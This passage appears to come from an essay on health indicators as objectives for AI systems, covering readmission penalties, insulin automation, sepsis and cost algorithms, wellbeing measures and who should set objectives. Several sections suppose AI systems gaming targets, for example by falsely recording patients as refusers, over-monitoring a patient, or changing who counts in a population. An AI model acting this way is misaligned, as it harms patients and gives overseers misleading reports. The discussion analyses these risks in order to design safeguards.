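Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million hospital stays and also found that deaths in the month after discharge increased for heart failure and pneumonia but not for heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed to return. However, the scheme had no significant association with deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that includes deaths in hospital. If hospitals had started sending dying patients home or to hospices sooner, deaths after discharge would have risen without anyone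 dying earlier.

Two other studies cast more doubt on the claim that the penalty caused deaths. Khera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising for years, and that the trend did not change when Congress passed the law or when penalties began. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals and found that those with larger falls in readmissions had, if anything, slightly better trends in mortality. If keeping patients out of hospital caused deaths, mortality should have risen most at those hospitals.

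The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the penalty caused deaths. It also can't rule out a small effect, because Medicare introduced the scheme nationwide without a randomised control group. ACCESS should provide better evidence.

The benefit may also be smaller than it first appeared. Ody and colleagues (2019) attributed about half of the apparent fall in readmissions to a billing change that let hospitals record more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker in the records, so the adjusted readmission rate fell even if the same number returned. Wadhera and colleagues (2019) found that total returns to hospital rose. More patients were returning to emergency departments or staying in hospital "under observation", neither of which counts as a readmission.

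Medicare has kept the penalty, but since late 2018 it has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of low-income patients, because hospitals that served poor communities had been losing the most money.

### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery gives software direct control over a powerful drug. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every few minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the dose. In most systems, the user still has to enter meals. Researchers judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of the day that blood sugar is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

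In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with an automated system and stayed at 59% with a sensor and an ordinary pump. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. People using the automated system also spent less time with dangerously low blood sugar, a harm that was more common with intensive treatment in ACCORD.

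Automated insulin systems can improve readings without making life with diabetes easier, because the equipment needs attention and sets off alarms. McAuley and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 120 adults to an automated system or their usual way of managing insulin. After six months, time in range was 15 percentage points higher with the system. People using it also felt more positive about managing their diabetes, and their distress and sleep quality were no worse. The improvement in wellbeing was modest, but few of the other targets in use have improved wellbeing at all in a randomised trial.

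Time in range can miss rare emergencies, because one 12-hour emergency in a year would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Karges and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 14,000 young people in four European countries who used insulin pumps with or without automation. Those with automation were less likely to fall into a coma from low blood sugar, but they had more ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when the body lacks insulin (1.7 cases per 100 person-years, compared with 1.0). The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it shows why doctors need to count emergencies separately.

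Use has grown since these trials. In December 2023, NICE recommended automated insulin delivery for many people with type 1 diabetes. In a trial of 319 people with type 2 diabetes, Kudva and colleagues (2025) found that HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.3 without it.

These systems have avoided the failures of the simulated insulin controllers partly because their software can change only the insulin dose, within limits, and is set to reach a target blood sugar level rather than to keep costs low. A user who feels unwell can also check the reading with a finger-prick test and switch the system off.

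### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a system called the AI Clinician to choose between 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. No bodily reading counted toward the reward, so improving a patient's blood pressure increased it only if that helped the patient survive. The reward also didn't depend on how survivors fared, so someone with severe brain damage counted the same as someone who went back to work.

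The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions and treated no patients itself. In another 79,073 admissions, death rates were lowest where doctors had given doses close to those the system recommended. But the recommended doses may not be the reason fewer patients died. If a patient is getting worse despite treatment, the doctor may raise the vasopressor dose above the recommendation, and the patient may then die of the illness rather than the dose.

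Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warned that records contain very little evidence about a sequence of treatments that doctors rarely chose. The AI Clinician makes 18 decisions over three days. If doctors happened to agree with it 80% of the time, independently at each step, the share of patients who received its recommendations throughout would be

0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.018,

or about 1,400 of the 79,073. If they agreed half the time, there would probably be none. Statistical methods can give extra weight to the few patients whose treatment matched, but the estimate then depends on what happened to a small number of people.

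A system can also learn to recommend harmful care when its data contain few examples of that care. Nearly all of the sickest patients receive aggressive treatment and many of them die, so the records associate aggressive treatment with death. Gottesman and colleagues describe learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for such patients, who had received it too rarely for the data to show how badly it would turn out. Rewarding survival doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from the data rather than the target.

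Festor and colleagues (2022) later tested the AI Clinician's safety by defining four dangerous situations, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure. The original system made fewer dangerous decisions than doctors in three of the four, and it improved further when the researchers penalised such decisions in its reward. A related system (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) recommended starting the drug vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas only 31% actually received it. Patients whose treatment matched the system's advice were less likely to die. Both studies used past records, so a randomised trial is still needed to test whether following the advice saves lives.

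### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems offer extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helped select these patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that patients who need more care have higher costs. It did not use race as an input.

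Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Health systems spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients, who often had worse access to care, than on White patients with the same number of conditions. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have missed this disparity. If the algorithm had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically selected instead of 17.7%.

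Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. In a test, the change reduced the difference in the number of chronic conditions by 84%. A 2024 federal rule requires health-care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision tools.

The number of recorded conditions is an imperfect target too. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, and the revised algorithm would underestimate their needs for the same reason as the original. Bodily indicators can help as a separate check when they aren't the algorithm's target. The researchers used laboratory results and blood pressure readings this way to confirm that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

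### Fitness trackers and sleep scores

Millions of people set themselves health targets using a watch or ring that tracks their body. Baron and colleagues (2017) coined the word "orthosomnia" for an unhealthy preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep data, and described three patients who trusted their trackers over other evidence about their sleep. Some people try to increase their recorded hours of sleep by spending longer in bed, which can make insomnia worse.

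Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but experiments confirm that the numbers alone can affect people. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia false feedback about their sleep. Those told they had slept badly felt sleepier and less alert during the day than those told they had slept well. Zahrt and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults watches, some of which were set to show 40% too few steps. People who saw the low counts had lower self-esteem, ate less healthily and ended up with higher blood pressure than people who saw accurate counts. An AI that shows people discouraging numbers to motivate them could therefore harm their health.

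Activity trackers make people more active on average. Ferguson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 39 earlier reviews of trials and estimated that trackers add about 1,800 steps a day and reduce weight by about one kilogram, but found little effect on quality of life. People given a tracker can also lose less weight than those given ordinary support. Jakicic and colleagues (2016) put 471 young adults on a weight-loss programme and, after six months, gave half of them a wearable device. At two years, those with the device had lost 3.5 kilograms and the others 5.9.

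### AI health coaches

In the best trial of an AI coach so far, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes to an AI-led programme or one with human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had reached a combined target for weight, physical activity or HbA1c. AI coaching was about as good as human coaching on this combined target. However, the trial had no untreated group, and its main result doesn't show whether participants felt better.

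In a smaller trial that did measure how patients felt, Nayak and colleagues (2023) gave 32 people with type 2 diabetes either ordinary care or a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under rules set by doctors. People with the assistant typically reached the right dose in 15 days, while most people in ordinary care had not reached it after eight weeks. Distress about diabetes fell in the assistant group and rose slightly in the ordinary-care group. An AI can apparently improve a health indicator and a patient's feelings together, at least over two months and with a well-understood drug.

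Most products now reaching patients are broader than these. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to a chatbot. Counsel Health (2026) plans to offer "AI-native" chronic care under ACCESS from early 2027 with Oura, which makes a sensor ring. *Withings Medical Launches AI-Backed Clinical Service for Continuous Chronic Disease Management* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Withings, which makes connected scales and blood pressure monitors, has set up a medical group to treat patients under the scheme.

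A company in that position can supply the monitor, choose the treatment and earn money when the reading falls. It has a reason to make its monitors convenient and its care effective, but also a reason not to search thoroughly for errors that make readings too low. As a check, someone with no stake in the payment could measure a random sample of patients with different equipment and ask them how they feel.

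## Choosing and limiting a health objective for a whole population

Even with accurate readings and honest answers, a health department would still have to decide how to spend its money. Suppose a district's fixed budget can pay for one of four programmes, and an AI system has to choose which one. The figures are invented.

| Programme | Patients brought to their blood pressure target | QALYs gained | WELLBYs gained |
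|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure control | 2,000 | 40 | 60 |
| A cancer drug | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Therapy for depression | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Home care for frail older people | 0 | 10 | 150 |

Most residents prefer home care, so an AI that follows their preference will fund it. An AI that maximises the number of patients who meet their treatment target will instead fund blood pressure control, one that maximises QALYs will fund the cancer drug, and one that maximises WELLBYs will fund therapy. The AI has the same forecasts in all four cases, so better forecasts would not settle which option to fund.

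The other three programmes score zero on the blood pressure target, so the AI would fund the blood pressure programme even if it reached only ten people. The target also doesn't measure how much each patient gains. Forty QALYs shared among 2,000 people is 0.02 each, or about a week in full health.

The cancer drug produces the most health, but QALYs leave out most of what home care does for lonely people and for the relatives who look after them. The WELLBY total includes those benefits and is three times as high for therapy as for the cancer drug. Some of that difference could come from therapy changing how patients use the scale. The total also gives no special weight to the fact that the cancer patients will die sooner without the drug.

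Home care may be popular for a reason that neither score measures, such as a wish to grow old among familiar neighbours. But a majority vote counts how many people prefer a programme without measuring how much each has at stake. Most residents expect to grow old and few expect to get a rare cancer, so the cancer patients would lose nearly every vote.

### Who gains and who loses

A total doesn't show how a programme shares out its benefits. The cancer drug's 50 QALYs could be two healthy years for each of 25 people or about five weeks for each of 500. A total can also conceal harm to one city or subgroup, as Stray (2020) warns in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*. If 98,000 residents gain 0.1 points of life satisfaction for a year and the other 2,000, whose clinic has closed, lose a whole point, the district's total still rises by 7,800 WELLBYs.

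Some groups may be more likely to lose out than others. Laukkonen and colleagues expect AI systems to favour people whose preferences are easiest to read or who have the most economic power, unless designers correct for this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on health-care AI, recommends building explicit fairness constraints into the optimisation.

Another option is to give some people's gains more weight. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes several ways to score a medical allocation, including the total expected gain in survival, the same total with extra weight for socially disadvantaged patients, and how evenly the allocation meets patients' needs. The weights can change the decision. If everyone who would get home care is disadvantaged and nobody who would get therapy is, home care scores higher on weighted WELLBYs once disadvantaged people's gains count more than twice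 as much as other people's.

The right weights may also depend on circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes rules that lean towards the highest total in a crisis and towards the worst off in times of plenty. The difficulty is that the level of welfare determines the weights, while the weights determine the level of welfare, so the rule has to find a level that is consistent with itself. A simple rule of this kind, for welfare between 0 and 1, is

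*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest, so *v* = average / (1 + average − lowest).

Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the AI can choose an unequal or an equal allocation.

| | Welfare of the two groups | Average | Lowest | Score *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty, unequal | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Plenty, equal | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Crisis, unequal | 0.09 and 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.069 |
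| Crisis, equal | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 |

The rule favors equality in times of plenty and a higher average in a crisis, even though the only difference is that every figure is a tenth as large. That makes sense in triage, where sharing scarce treatment evenly might save nobody. But it also weakens protection for the worst off when they are in the most danger.

### People who refuse and people who are hard to reach

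If an AI is scored on the share of patients who reach a health target, it has a reason to keep pressing a patient who refuses tablets. If designers leave refusers out of the count, it has a reason to record difficult patients as refusers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have reached their target. Recording 200 of the others as refusers would raise the success rate from 50% to 62.5% without helping anyone. It would be safer to report refusals separately and have someone independent contact a sample of the patients recorded as refusing.

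Both problems have already arisen with an AI system in India. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the AI system that chose whom to call and served more than 350,000 mothers from April 2022.

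SAHELI's reward for each mother is 1 in any week in which she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The system estimates how likely she is to listen next week with and without a call. It uses these estimates to calculate a priority score, the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. The score is high for women whom a call would persuade to listen, and low for those who would listen anyway or would not listen even if called. A woman with a dangerous pregnancy gets no extra weight, because the reward is the same for every listener.

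ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change, so the system could select each woman only once. This limit protects people who don't want to be persuaded, though it may lower the score. In a later trial, women were eligible for a call only if they had answered at least one message in the previous four weeks, which showed that their number still worked. This rule uses scarce staff sensibly, but it leaves out women who have lost access to a phone, some of whom may need help most.

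An AI can also improve a population's score by changing who belongs to the population. A district's average health rises if its frailest residents move to a nursing home across the boundary, and its total health rises if healthy families move in. The best protection is to list everyone before the programme begins and follow them all, including those who leave or die. The list still omits children born later and outsiders whom the system affects. Stray gives the example of a navigation system that sends traffic down a quiet street whose residents may never have used it. He argues that designers should state whom they are counting before they intervene.

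### Acceptable ranges

Setting an acceptable range is one way to use an indicator without maximising it. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) illustrates this kind of control with a thermostat, which switches the heating on only when the temperature falls below a set point. If the retired teacher's AI assistant earned a point for each day her systolic pressure was between 120 and 139, it would earn no extra points by adding the third drug, because two drugs already keep her at 135.

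A range therefore addresses the problem of pushing a reading too far. It doesn't help when a treatment does harm that the reading doesn't capture, as flecainide probably did. A system can also go to extremes to keep a reading in range. If the teacher's blood pressure is in range on 95% of days, an assistant that maximises her score could wake her twice a night to measure it, to try to reach 99%. Designers would need to limit the assistant's effort as well as the reading, for instance by letting it do nothing once 90% of days are in range.

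For a population, the target range has to apply to each person rather than to the population average. A district with an average systolic pressure of 130 mmHg could contain many people at 170 and many whose pressure is so low that they faint when they stand up.

### Health floors

A floor makes health a constraint on the AI and leaves its main objective to something else, such as reported wellbeing:

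maximise wellbeing, subject to *hᵢ* ≥ *h*ₘᵢₙ for every person *i*.

Here *hᵢ* is person *i*'s health and *h*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest acceptable level. This floor stops the AI from sacrificing one person's basic health for small benefits to many others, which maximizing any total of people's health would allow.

But some people are too ill for any treatment to bring them up to the floor, and an AI that took the constraint literally might spend the whole budget trying. A better floor guarantees an offer of care, such as pain relief within a day, rather than a level of health. Patients can then refuse the care without causing the AI to violate the constraint.

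The level of a floor can also decide the outcome. Suppose the district requires its programme to produce a minimum number of QALYs and otherwise maximises WELLBYs. It would choose therapy if the minimum were 20 QALYs, but at 35 therapy would no longer qualify and it would choose the cancer drug. Once an option meets the minimum, additional QALYs do not affect the choice. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly criticise AI safety rules for specifying what a system must not do but not what it would mean to serve people well.

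### Several measures with no fixed exchange rate

If no single measure is adequate, the AI could report several. The temptation is to combine them into one score, such as

score = *k* × QALYs + WELLBYs,

where *k* is the number of WELLBYs that one QALY is worth. Therapy wins if *k* is below 10 and the cancer drug wins if it is above 10. The British Treasury's values for the two units imply a *k* of about 5.4, which favours therapy. However, adding them counts some benefits twice, since better health is one of the things that raises life satisfaction.

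No value of *k* favours the other two programmes, because the cancer drug beats blood pressure control on both QALYs and WELLBYs, and therapy beats home care on both. If QALYs and WELLBYs covered everything that mattered, an AI could safely discard blood pressure control and home care without an exchange rate. But home care must be reconsidered if residents' preferences count as a third measure. Designers therefore make much of the decision when they choose which measures to include, before anyone debates the exchange rate.

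Keeping the measures separate prevents the AI from hiding a disputed value judgement in a formula and makes it harder to achieve a gain on one measure through an unnoticed loss on another. Officials still have to make that judgement. If they fund therapy instead of the cancer drug, they accept 20 fewer QALYs for 200 more WELLBYs, whether or not they write down an exchange rate. Van der Maden and colleagues list the difficulty of measuring such trade-offs among the main challenges in designing AI for wellbeing.

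People can make the judgement without agreeing on a single rate. Stray describes WeBuildAI, a method researchers used with a non-profit that delivers donated food. Donors, drivers, charities and others may disagree about how much a driver's time matters compared with a neighbourhood's poverty. Each participant worked with the researchers to build a model of their preferred trade-offs. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a ranked-choice vote among the models decides who receives it. The district could do the same with models built by patients, carers and taxpayers, although someone would still have to decide how many votes each group gets.

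### An AI that is unsure of its objective

The designs so far assume that the AI knows its objective and its limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers machines that are uncertain about what people want. In what he and his colleagues call an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine learns about them from what the person says and does, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction.

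Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that residents' welfare depends mainly on what WELLBYs measure and a 40% chance that it depends mainly on being able to stay at home.

| | Value if WELLBYs matter most (60%) | Value if staying at home matters most (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund therapy now | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Fund home care now | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Ask first, then choose | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

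Asking is worth 2.4 units more than funding therapy immediately, so the AI should ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain. If it were 98% sure that WELLBYs matter most, asking would be worth only 0.12 units. An AI that is confidently wrong will therefore rarely ask, so its designers' initial assumptions matter a great deal.

This approach addresses the danger of pursuing a faulty objective without noticing the fault. The AI in Liu and colleagues' method instead prepares for the worst objective consistent with its data, without asking anyone which objective is right. However, an AI that asks can influence the answers by how it words the question, and some patients can't answer. In a population, people will also give conflicting answers, so even if the AI learned everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still need a rule for combining them.

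### Patients' own goals

The AI could also measure success by goals that patients set for themselves. If the teacher's goal were to take a daily walk, the AI would count the loss of that walk against the third drug.

Judging a programme by the share of patients who achieve their goals, however, gives its AI an incentive to suggest easy ones. A man recovering from a stroke might accept "walk to the front door" when he could have learned to walk to the shops. Someone independent of the programme should therefore help patients set their goals. Even then, the results would be a poor basis for dividing a budget, because a patient who met a goal of running a marathon would count the same as one who met a goal of sitting up without pain.

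### Checking against what happens later

Any of these designs can go wrong in unforeseen ways, so a health department also has to check whether people are better off years later. In an early trial of SAHELI with 23,003 women, the fall in listening over seven weeks was 32% smaller in the group where the AI chose whom to call than in a group that got no calls. When health workers called women in rotation, the fall was 5% smaller, which could easily be chance. A later version, trained directly on the final decisions, reduced the fall by 31%, compared with 10% for its predecessor. But these results are for listening for 30 seconds, which is only a proxy for healthier mothers and babies.

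In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls also changed what women did. They randomly divided 34,453 women into two groups and used the AI to select women in both, but health workers called only the selected women in one group. In a survey after the birth, calcium use was 28% higher among the women who had received a call (p = 0.041) and iron use was 22% higher (p = 0.098). Only the calcium result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05). The survey had 23 questions, so about one would be expected to meet that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect.

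The trial compared only women who answered the survey and, among those selected for a call, only women who had answered the call. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups to reduce the resulting bias. The evidence that the AI improved behaviour is therefore encouraging but not strong, and taking a supplement is not the same as being healthier. Even so, few health AI projects have tested their proxy against anything closer to their goal.

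When a change is evaluated also matters. Stray recounts how YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, the affected users were watching half a percent less, but after three months they were watching more than before. Anyone who judged the change by its first weeks would have reversed it. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a more general mismatch between wellbeing, which changes slowly, and AI systems, which adjust quickly. An AI that updates every day could make hundreds of changes before the first annual survey.

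Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that long-term effects are hard to attribute to an AI, since a person's life changes for many other reasons. Panel studies and diaries are also hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after developers have built the system. A randomised control group helps with attribution, but not with the delay. If early results can't show whether a programme is doing lasting harm, the department should expand it slowly and keep it reversible.

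### Should AI aim at wellbeing?

Stray supports putting wellbeing measures into the objectives of large AI systems and of the teams that manage them. His proposal has four steps: involve the affected community, choose a measure, use it to guide managers or algorithms, and evaluate the results. He argues that giving users more control is not enough, because most people leave settings at their defaults and choices that suit each individual can add up to a bad result for everyone.

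In 2018 Facebook began promoting posts it predicted would lead to "meaningful social interactions", citing research that linked these to wellbeing. It estimated that changes to its videos had reduced time spent on the site by about 5%, so it was willing to give up some use of its product. But Stray found no public record that the company had consulted the people affected or measured whether they became happier or healthier.

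Van der Maden and colleagues go further and describe wellbeing as a "singular, overarching aim" for AI. They also want to involve communities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they worked with students and staff at a university to develop a wellbeing questionnaire, and collected data from 20,311 people over two years. In an experiment with 1,719 people, the questionnaire had more predictive value than others and people preferred using it. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the whole system improved anyone's wellbeing. The evidence for their design method is also indirect. In *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024), experts gave moderately high ratings to novice designers' ideas, but nobody measured the effects on users.

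Laukkonen and colleagues also want AI to promote flourishing, but they oppose reducing it to one quantity to maximise. They argue that a good life can include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering, and that an AI optimising a single proxy such as happiness could distort the life it is supposed to improve. For example, a daughter who nurses her dying father may report the lowest happiness of her life that year and still never wish she had done otherwise. Denton and colleagues likewise reject a single fixed conception of long-term welfare. They want developers to state whose welfare a system promotes, over what period and according to which values.

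The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that wellbeing data can show that a system is failing. Stray warns that strongly optimising a narrow measure leads to manipulation and side effects, and he wants people to supervise the system and change its measures as conditions change. Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to track users' moods, loneliness and skills over long periods. The two sides differ more on whether an AI should try to raise a wellbeing score directly, and the evidence on reward hacking favours caution. But as Stray points out, a system without a chosen measure of wellbeing will by default optimise some other measure, such as time spent or money saved.

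### Who sets the objective

Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. They favour many centres of oversight over a single one, so that different communities can adapt AI systems to their own values. They cite an early experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Developers who consult the public still decide what to do with the answers. OpenAI, for example, surveyed more than 1,000 people about its own rules and adopted some of their suggestions but rejected others as too risky.

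Dividing authority works well for decisions about one person's treatment. The teacher can choose her walk over a slightly lower risk of stroke without imposing that choice on her neighbour. Dividing authority doesn't work for the district's budget, because money spent on home care can't also buy the cancer drug. Budget decisions need an institution that residents can question and replace, along with protection for minorities such as the cancer patients.

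In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much of this authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He denied wanting to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

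In the district's case, an AI may forecast how many QALYs each programme will produce better than any official, but deciding whether to choose a programme by QALYs, WELLBYs or residents' wishes is an act of government. An AI can easily end up making that decision by accident. If it recommends only therapy and a busy official approves it in a minute, the AI has in practice chosen the objective as well as the programme. Showing the official all four programmes, with the measure on which each ranks first, would leave the choice of objective to someone residents can hold responsible.
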